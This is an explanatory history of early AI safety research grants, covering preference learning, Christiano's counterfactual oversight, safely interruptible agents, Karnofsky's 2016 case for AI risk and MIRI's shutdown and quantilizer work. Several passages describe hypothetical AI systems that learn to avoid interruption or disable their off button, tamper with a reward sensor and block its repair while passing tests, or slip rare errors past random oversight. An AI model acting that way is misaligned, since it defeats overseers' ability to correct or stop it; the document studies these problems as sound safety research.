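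Steinhardt wrote his doctoral thesis on robust learning. With Liang and others, he studied how to prove that small, deliberate changes to an input cannot fool a model, and how attackers can get corrupted training data past a defence. He later became a professor at Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy funded students to work on robustness and other subjects. Anqi Liu, Ziebart's co-author, now runs her own research at Johns Hopkins University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Anqi Liu*, she still works on cautious prediction under covariate shift, and has more recently worked on conformal prediction and on calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

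Meanwhile, the subject had become a normal part of machine learning research. In 2019, ICML hosted a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning, whose organisers gave the example of a network for reading handwritten digits that is highly confident when shown pictures of cats. Public money followed in 2023, when the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania. That is more than FLI gave to all 37 of its projects. In February 2025, researchers from the programme met others in AI safety at the university to work out a new research agenda.

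The early methods don't transfer easily to large language models. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so it is unclear what would count as an object of an unknown kind. Nobody can check whether every model consistent with a chatbot's training text would give the same answer. If three chatbots learned from much the same web pages, they will share many of the same mistakes, so their agreement on an answer will make them look more accurate than they are.

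## Projects on flawed human choices, oversight and interruption

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Russell's team extended, depends on a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people pick the best available option, apart from random mistakes. Owain Evans, a postdoctoral researcher at FHI in Oxford, received $227,212 to work out what a system should infer when that assumption is false. He shared the project with Andreas Stuhlmüller, then at Stanford.

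### Why the usual assumption misleads

Random mistakes in people's choices mostly cancel out, but systematic ones don't. If someone who prefers tea picks up coffee by mistake one day in ten, an observer who counts cups will still correctly conclude that they prefer tea. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still wrongly infer that they value smoking.

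The paper covers two kinds of systematic error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also be time-inconsistent, making plans and later abandoning them. A standard model of time inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the 30th day comes.

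Some people see this coming. Evans and colleagues therefore modelled a "naive" planner, who expects to keep her present preferences, and a "sophisticated" one, who correctly predicts that they will change. Both value an action a in situation s, at delay d, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where U is the action's immediate value, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner assumes that she will choose as if the options were still d + 1 steps away. The sophisticated planner sets the delay to 0, because that is how the choice will feel when she gets there. Each then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(α·EU), so she makes fewer random slips when α is large.

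### The donut store and the café

In the paper's main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Beth reaches the café by taking a longer route that avoids the store. To see why, suppose that both women value the donuts at 10 and the café at 24, that k = 1, and that each step of the walk adds 1 to the delay. The donut store is two steps away. The café is four steps away by the short route and six by the long one.

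| | Donuts | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Value at the donut store's door | 10 | 8 | – |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café by the short route, but changes her mind at the door of the donut shop. Beth knows that she would also end up eating donuts if she went that way. She therefore compares options valued at 3.3 and 3.4, and takes the long route.

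An observer who knows that Alice is naive can estimate from her route how much she values the café. It must be worth more than 16.7 to her, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 30, or she would have walked past the donuts. She therefore prefers the café, even though she ate donuts. An observer who assumed that she always chooses well would conclude that she prefers the donuts.

The algorithm models many possible people, with different values, beliefs, levels of impatience and rates of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. It then uses Bayes' rule to assign each a probability. Often several explanations remain. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, for example, she may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut.

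In a third example, the same person goes out for lunch three times and chooses donuts twice and the café once. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts, and can explain the café visit only as a random mistake.

### Comparison with human judgments

Nobody can measure a preference directly, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with the judgments of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations for each route after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people who had not seen that evidence wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's three highest-rated, and false beliefs and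 plain preferences ranked above temptation for both.

The result for the three lunches is much weaker. Of the 50 people who saw them, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, compared with the model's 59%. The margin of error for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 percentage points, so people in general may be evenly split. An even split would still be some evidence for the model's approach, since people who only counted visits would nearly all have said donuts.

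Agreement with people is a limited test because it shows only that an algorithm reasons about others roughly as people do, and people can be wrong about each other. The paper listed a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities. The proposal included tests on real-world data, but the first-year work described in Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) uses small invented scenarios. A second paper extended the work to people who plan only a short way ahead, and showed that an algorithm can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about them if it assumes they choose optimally.

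Evans also led the writing of a free online textbook, agentmodels.org, which teaches these models to readers who know some mathematics and programming but no AI. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Hadfield-Menell about assistance games, helped with the book. Evans hoped it would draw new people into AI safety, as similar material had done before.

By 2018 he was less hopeful about learning values from behaviour alone. In an interview, *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), he imagined someone who promises to clean the house and then goes to a party instead. The person might be biased or might value living for the moment, and watching them can't settle which. He said that one of the project's results was "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why". If the same behaviour fits two different sets of values, more of the same data won't help, and a system needs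 either stronger assumptions about people or another kind of evidence.

Researchers are still trying to relax the assumption of optimal choice, though Evans's particular solution has lasted less well than the problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study a system that watches someone who is still learning a task. They assume either that the learner's average loss from not having used the best strategy shrinks to zero, or that her choices settle into the same exponential rule that Evans used. They prove guarantees for some algorithms and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects inverse reinforcement learning to economics, warns that real demonstrations are noisy and that a model's list of features will always miss something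 the expert cared about. *SPLASH!* (2025) combines flawed demonstrations with another kind of evidence, people's stated preferences.

### Christiano's proposal for oversight

Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a project on human oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) reproduces his proposal. Having a person approve every decision makes an AI system safer but slow and expensive, while a system that pursues a goal alone is fast but dangerous when the goal is wrong. Christiano wanted to study a system that makes the decisions its human operator would have made if asked.

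The system asks the operator about a small, random share of its decisions and learns from the answers. For all other decisions, it acts on its prediction of what the operator would have said. If it makes a million decisions a day and asks about one in 10,000, the operator gets 100 questions, which take a little over eight hours at five minutes each. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by Christiano on the AI alignment website Arbital, lists the advantages. One person can oversee many machines, the machines don't have to wait, and the operator can think longer and so make fewer mistakes.

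This is close to how developers already build such systems. They collect examples with the right answers, train a system on them, and then put it to use. Christiano proposed continuing to collect them after the system is in use, so that the examples always come from the decisions it currently faces. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, he argued that the idea only looks strange because of how he had presented it, and that an analysis of it would apply to ordinary supervised learning "more or less directly".

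He named two difficulties in the proposal. The first is that the system may predict the operator wrongly and do harm. Random questions expose common errors quickly but rare ones very slowly. In the example above, a mistake made once in a million decisions happens about once a day, but the operator will be asked about it only once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, which is far too late if the mistake is catastrophic.

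The second difficulty is that some decisions are too complex for the operator to judge unaided. In those cases, even a perfect prediction of the operator's answer can be wrong, because the operator may misunderstand the decision. Researchers now study both the cost and the limits of human judgment under the name scalable oversight.

The Future of Life Institute's list of 43 publications includes nothing by Christiano, and its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) says only that he "considered how we can supervise increasingly powerful AIs". He published his ideas in online essays instead. He must have had the central idea before he received the grant, since he had applied to study it. The grant was $50,000, which by Open Philanthropy's estimate would not have covered one graduate student for a year, so at most it paid for some of his time.

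By early 2017, according to MIRI (2017), he had divided the control of AI into three directions: reliability and robustness, reward learning, and "deliberation and amplification". The last is a response to his second difficulty and means using AI systems to help people think through decisions they could not judge alone.

### From oversight to human feedback

Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to work on alignment at OpenAI, where, as Filan notes, he eventually ran the language model alignment team. That year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used an early form of RLHF, the method that laboratories now apply to chatbots. People compared short clips of a system's behaviour instead of written answers, and they saw less than 1% of what the system did.

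The 2017 paper closely resembles his FLI proposal. In both, people judge a small sample of cases, and the system uses predictions of their judgment for the rest. But the operator in the proposal says what to do, while the judges in the paper only say which of two results is better. The 2017 paper's system can therefore discover behaviour that no judge would have thought of, as well as behaviour that the predictor wrongly rates highly.

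Work on language models followed. In *Publications*, Christiano lists papers on training them from human preferences (2019), summarising text (2020) and summarising whole books (2021). The 2021 paper addresses his second difficulty. Its model summarises short passages and then summarises the summaries, so a person can check one step without reading the book.

Christiano worked for OpenAI during this later work, which can't be credited to his small FLI grant. But FLI's program had ties to several other people involved. It had funded Long Ouyang, a co-author of the 2020 and 2021 papers, to study software that writes programs from a user's description. Such software can be truthful without being helpful. For example, it might return just "a" when asked for a word that starts with the letter "a". According to FLI, Nisan Stiennon, the lead author of the 2020 paper, was at Google when he attended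 two of the 2016 workshops that its grants helped to fund. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 and 2021 papers, was the first author of a mathematical paper on FLI's list. Dario Amodei, another of Christiano's co-authors, had sat on FLI's review panel.

These connections suggest that FLI was good at finding people who would matter. They are weak evidence that it changed what those people did, because almost anyone who worked on AI safety in 2016 would have come across FLI's money somewhere. Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the grants, all to members of the effective altruism community, would have been "somewhat likely" to lead to similar work without the competition. It didn't name them, but Christiano's is an obvious candidate. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

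Evans also took up Christiano's approach. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute recommended $225,000 for him to study "factored cognition", which breaks a hard question into steps small enough for people to follow. He told Davey it was unclear how widely this could work, since people often rely on intuitions they can't break down.

Complex work remains difficult to judge. On its alignment blog, Anthropic recommends research into whether a model reaches a good answer "for the right reason", partly to improve oversight during training. Counterfactual oversight did not check this, because the operator judged only the decision. A system that made acceptable decisions for bad reasons would pass, and those reasons could later produce a bad decision in a case the operator had not examined.

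### Safely interruptible agents

Oversight also requires that people can stop a machine, but a machine that learns from rewards may learn the wrong behavior from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. This lowers its average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in. In other cases, a robot might learn to disable its off button.

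A safely interruptible agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. More exactly, however often people interrupt it, its own policy must in the long run become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's actions:

P(a) = θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy it must follow during an interruption (such as stopping), I is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the chance that the button works. The value of θ must start below 1 because an agent that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what to do there. It must then rise towards 1.

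Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms keep a running estimate Q of how much each action is worth, and update it after every step towards a target, where r is the reward, s′ the next situation and γ a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Suppose, leaving out the discount, that carrying a box outside is worth 1 to the warehouse robot and standing still there is worth 0. When the operator stops the robot, Q-learning still uses the 1 because carrying remains the best action available, so its estimate for going outside stays at 1. Sarsa uses the 0 on the half of trips when the robot is stopped, so its estimate falls to 0.5 and the robot stays inside to sort boxes. A simple fix is for Sarsa to update during an interruption with an action drawn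 from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. The result is less reassuring as engineering, because with the schedule in their proof, the interruption button would work about 93% of the time after a million steps and 95% after a billion. They left open whether this probability could rise faster.

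The approach also has a drawback, since an agent that ignores interruptions can't prepare for them. If a robot lost power at 2 a.m. every night, its owners would want it to put down anything fragile first. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

FLI can claim only modest credit for this paper. Laurent Orseau, its first author, worked at Google DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and was also a research associate at MIRI. According to Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, his FHI fellowship was named after Alexander Tamas. The acknowledgements list Tamas and colleagues at all three organisations, but not FLI. FLI presumably counted the paper because Bostrom's centre had reported it. DeepMind's involvement is also important because it shows that a leading AI company was willing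 to put its name to research on shutting AI down. MIRI (2016) described the press coverage, which included the BBC and *Newsweek*, as "often hyperbolic".

The paper left open whether its result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of small test environments from DeepMind, including one where a safe agent should leave alone a button that disables interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy gradient methods, a common family of direct methods, are not safely interruptible unmodified, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Developers now mostly use policy gradients when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so the favourable result for Q-learning doesn't cover these models.

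A language model can also learn about shutdown from text before anyone interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong's fix removes bias that comes from experiencing interruptions, but not bias that comes from text. Corrigibility research from 2025, such as *Corrigibility Transformation*, still shares their aim of a machine that has no reason to resist shutdown, but pursues it by changing the machine's goal.

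## Why Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016

Open Philanthropy entered the field as FLI's junior partner in the 2015 competition. A year later it made AI risk one of its own main priorities, largely because its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had changed his mind. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, had argued in 2012 that donors would probably do more good by withholding money from MIRI than by giving it.

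### From critic to supporter

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from supporters of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalled that he found the subject fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments he didn't know about. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money.

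Karnofsky gave his full reasons two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which made three main objections. One concerned the "Friendly" AI that the institute hoped to design, whose goals would match what people want. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

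Karnofsky's second objection was that AI need not have goals at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He called this kind of software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent", which carries out the action it scores highest. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and that this would be much safer. Third, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, such as a sudden jump to general intelligence.

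He also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few impressive achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that, in general, either the complaints were correct or the institute had not yet answered them clearly.

None of this was an argument that AI was safe, and the first objection even implies that the problem is harder than the institute believed. Karnofsky thought the second might explain the experts' silence, but he later gave it much less weight. In reinforcement learning, an agent may be easier to build than a tool, and deep learning makes it hard to see how a system reached its answer. AI companies now sell agents that send email and make purchases for their users, which supports his later view.

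His view of the experts also changed after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and he heard few concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 his staff began a "shallow investigation", a brief study of a possible cause.

The staff disagreed about the results. Alexander Berger, a senior colleague of Karnofsky's, ranked AI third in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), after biosecurity and geoengineering, and was not confident that it belonged even there. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not expect powerful autonomous systems to develop rapidly and become dangerous, but he had not seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their view. Karnofsky added a note that he found the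 cause considerably more promising, because the stakes could justify work with only a small chance of mattering.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, since MIRI had made similar arguments with little success. But the book won wide attention, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that value alignment was a real problem. The book's critics did not use Karnofsky's tool argument, and he found the arguments they did use weak. Reports from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico then convinced him that the experts had no counterarguments he hadn't heard. He decided that no academic field had real expertise on AI risk, so he gave little weight to the lack of expert support.

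That conclusion is reasonable, but if nobody is an expert, nobody is in a good position to catch mistakes, and the people who had thought hardest about the subject were mostly those who already believed in it. For example, Open Philanthropy treated FLI's open letter as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, which makes the letter weak evidence. Its 2015 overview said that if they did support this research, that was a reason to take the risk seriously. If they had signed without meaning to support it, they had not engaged with the question, and that was also a reason for concern.

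### From second place to first

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It already considered AI highly important, but did not know what would still need funding after Musk's $10 million donation. FLI's competition then attracted more good proposals than it could pay for, which partly resolved that uncertainty.

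GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (September 2015) reported that AI had risen in priority and might need a full-time specialist. The staff also admitted spending too much time on the FLI grant, at the expense of their search for a biosecurity specialist. They had begun working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, on a survey of the whole field.

Karnofsky (2016) announced the decision on 29 April in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would give it much of their own time. Open Philanthropy aimed to recommend at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. There it was betting the time of its senior staff, which was its scarcest resource. It soon found grants to make as well. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of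 Artificial Intelligence*, a press report from that September, put its total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million.

### Importance

Open Philanthropy judged every cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance depends on how many people a problem affects and how deeply. For AI, the argument rested on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of these would meet:

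- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that goes on to drive such a change
- AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, as of 2016, at about the cost of employing people
- a technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a change

Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

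Holden Karnofsky drew partly on surveys of experts to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. In the survey he thought most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024, but Karnofsky suspected that people had answered off the cuff. He learned even less from trends in computing power.

Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah. With three others, they listed the main things that people could do and AI could not. It was not clear that the list was very long, and many of the problems seemed as if they might share solutions. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough. The group's combined estimates also pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

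This was a thin basis for a major decision. The three advisers were Karnofsky's friends and early in their careers, the list was unpublished, and he did not expect outsiders to find the argument convincing. Still, he did not give every exciting technology a 10% chance. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

The forecast is only that AI might change the world, and he expected most of the changes to be good. In his main post arguing for the cause, which Open Philanthropy published in May 2016, he was most concerned about misuse by governments or terrorists and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly stated goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

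A 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years cuts a cause's expected value to a tenth, so to be a better cause than the alternatives, AI would have to matter more than ten times as much if it did arrive. Open Philanthropy had considered US policy reforms, some of which could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But Karnofsky thought a second industrial revolution that might go either very well or very badly was important enough to make up for the low probability.

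### Neglectedness

A cause is neglected if few others are working on it or paying for it. AI research was growing fast and had plenty of corporate money, but only a few organisations worked mainly on the risks of AI. Their staff rarely had much experience in mainstream machine learning, and mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to study those risks.

In 2015, Karnofsky worried that the events that had convinced him of the cause's importance had convinced everyone else too, and that it would no longer be neglected. By May 2016 he was less worried. Musk had turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder as large. Some government agencies were interested but seemed to be heavily constrained.

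The weak point in the case for funding this work was that several AI laboratories had already expressed interest in reducing the risks. Karnofsky conceded that they and other researchers might end up covering everything he planned to fund, and his only answer was that nobody was doing so yet.

### Tractability

Karnofsky's greatest doubt had been about tractability, the test of whether money can make a difference. He had thought that transformative AI would work so differently from existing systems that technical research done before it arrived would probably be useless.

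Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, if transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, it was more likely to resemble existing systems, so early research was more likely to apply. Second, his advisers had shown him specific problems that researchers could start on. For example, a reinforcement learning system playing a video game can score points only by playing well, but a more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, and then prevent anyone from repairing the sensor. This would technically be a perfect solution to the problem its designers had set. The system might also pass every test, because it might try this only after learning a great deal about the world. In June 2016 Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and others that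 describes this problem and several more.

Karnofsky's fallback argument was that the grants would help build a field. Even if the first projects came to nothing, they would train people who could work on the problem later, and philanthropy could support a field for decades without expecting quick results. This argument makes the case more robust but harder to disprove, since almost any grant to a capable researcher adds someone to the field. Karnofsky partly guarded against this by saying the work itself should be good and plausibly useful. On tractability, he saw "real questions" about how much useful work anyone could do so early, but he thought the potential was reasonable given how well the cause did on the other two tests.

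### Hits-based giving

A cause with such uncertain results would have failed GiveWell's usual standards, which favour charities with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016), published a month before the posts on AI, explains why Open Philanthropy used different standards. Open Philanthropy expected a few enormous successes to account for most of the good it did and make up for many failures. At an event the next year, Karnofsky described this approach as in some ways "the opposite philosophy from GiveWell" (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

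The first two rows of the table are his own example. The third changes one number.

| Grant of $1 million | Chance of success | Deaths prevented if it succeeds | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| Risky | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Risky, with a larger benefit | 10% | 8,000 | 800 |

The first two grants have the same expected value. The third is better than either, although it will fail nine times out of ten.

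A funder that thinks this way has to make many grants. With ten independent grants like the third, there is still a 35% chance that all of them fail, and with 30 the chance is about 4%. But grants on AI risk are not independent. If catastrophic accidents turn out to be easy to prevent, most of the technical grants lose much of their value together. Open Philanthropy also funded unrelated causes, such as farm animal welfare, which protected it against this.

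Under this approach, Open Philanthropy would look for unusual people whose work excited a staff member with deep knowledge of the subject, and would give those people money with few conditions. It would not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, because the best opportunities might have none of these.

Karnofsky relied mainly on history as evidence that such bets pay off. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Reading about cases like these also weakened his old belief that good ideas nearly always come from trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. Funders of AI safety had little chance to work this way, because nobody could observe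 whether a grant had prevented a disaster decades later.

Famous successes don't show how many similar bets failed. Karnofsky replied that his examples came from a short list of prominent philanthropists, so they were unlikely to be a few lucky winners among thousands. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't give a success rate. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study to estimate that rate. The rate matters because if the third grant in the table had a 5% chance of success instead of 10%, its expected value would be 400 deaths prevented, and the safe grant would be better.

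### Risks and objections

Karnofsky listed several ways the decision could turn out badly. Publicity about AI risk had already led to exaggerated news stories, and more publicity could turn AI researchers against the subject. It could also lead to premature regulation, which he thought might slow useful technology or drive research abroad. He planned to keep talking about AI's benefits and to consult leading researchers before making large grants.

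Open Philanthropy had argued in 2015 that governments might regulate AI anyway, and that careful analysis would improve their rules. It also thought visible technical work on safety would probably make regulation seem less necessary. This is plausible for technical research but less convincing for policy research. Karnofsky worried that people he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

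He also accepted that the effort might be futile, because the technology was distant and poorly understood. He therefore preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures, and above all work that would increase the number of able people thinking about the problem.

Another danger was that he and his advisers, several of them friends from the effective altruism community, were reinforcing one another's views. To test this, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke with 25. About three-quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive, and Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so those interviewed were probably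 more supportive than the field as a whole.

Other objections came from outside. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky accepted that some kinds of AI could be that far away, but he had found no systematic argument for such a long timeline, and the surveys suggested much earlier dates.

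Some people told Holden Karnofsky to discount researchers' forecasts heavily because AI had a history of false alarms. He agreed that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one early period, but thought they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s.

The hardest objection was one Karnofsky had once made himself, when supporters of MIRI told him that its goal was so important that even a minuscule chance of success justified a donation. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Karnofsky still rejected this reasoning in 2016. He replied that 10% was not a minuscule probability, and that he had reached it by investigating the question and might well have arrived at a lower number.

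This answers only half of the objection. The 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, but a grant's value also depends on the chance that it prevents a disaster. Karnofsky gave no figure for that second chance, which could be very small. He could fairly say that the same is true of most grants for early-stage research.

### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast runs until May 2036, so a little over half of its 20 years have passed. AI has not yet met any part of Karnofsky's detailed definition, but it has made substantial progress towards the first.

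In 2016 he understood that deep learning systems had trouble with logical reasoning. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version. Running a whole research project is still harder for AI. In a test the research group Epoch AI reported the same month, two advanced models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments but failed to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found.

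The second part of the definition, about jobs, is further from being met. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has shown that AI can do most of the world's farming, building and care work. As for the third part, no AI-based weapon or surveillance system has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The reasoning behind the forecast of "at least 10%" has held up well, though no single outcome can prove the forecast itself right or wrong. Karnofsky's main claim was that a few very general methods might be enough for a huge range of intellectual work, and one family of methods, deep learning, now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and forecast hurricanes. With more than nine years left in the forecast period, 10% looks too low.

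## MIRI's grants from both funders

In 2015 FLI's panel recommended $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein, a research fellow at MIRI. Only three project grants in that round were larger. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, whose leader had advised against donating to MIRI in 2012, asked a dozen reviewers to assess MIRI's research. Although most of them were unimpressed, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000.

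### Fallenstein's project

The proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* compares MIRI's method to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. In 1903, long before anyone built a multistage rocket, Tsiolkovsky described a toy model of one and derived the equation for a rocket's ideal motion. The comparison is a little generous, because Tsiolkovsky could start from Newton's laws, while nobody in 2015 knew what principles an advanced AI would run on.

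One aim was a better model of a "corrigible" agent, which has no incentive to resist when its programmers correct it. Russell's group relied on the robot's uncertainty about what people want, while MIRI looked for preferences that would directly make an agent corrigible. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) describes a small version of MIRI's problem, called the shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, but have no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

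If the agent values finishing its task at 10, it has a reason to disable the shutdown button when it values shutting down at 0, and a reason to press the button itself when it values shutting down at 12. Valuing both at exactly 10 removes these incentives, but also leaves the agent no reason to keep the button working. The project found partial solutions at best.

Another aim was to describe agents that are part of their own environment. Textbook models put the agent outside the world it acts on. A real program runs on a computer inside that world, so it can damage its own hardware or meet copies of itself, and it can't store a complete model of a world that contains it. The team also hoped to start on "ontology identification", the problem of translating a goal from one model of the world to another. For example, a goal about atoms needs translating if the system adopts a model in which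 atoms aren't basic objects.

The third aim was cooperation between agents. Andrew Critch's paper for the project concerns programs that can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If each program cooperates when it can prove that the other will, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both find the proof and cooperate, despite the apparent circularity. Earlier results of this kind applied to idealised agents with impossible computing powers, and according to Kumar, Critch gave the first proof for actual programs. In another paper for the project, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed that agents that initially know little about one another can learn to play approximately the best responses to each other's strategies.

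### Quantilizers

Taylor, one of MIRI's few researchers with machine learning experience, wrote the paper on quantilizers. It starts from the paperclip problem, which is that the highest-scoring action may be an unforeseen disaster when the goal leaves out something people care about. Taylor proposed a system that picks at random from the high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one.

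A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action if, for instance, a person were doing the job. The system ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones, which together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

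With q = 1, the system imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might conceivably take.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any harm c(a) that the goal leaves out, as long as c is never negative,

E_P[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

A system that picks from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the person it imitates, even if its designers don't know what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

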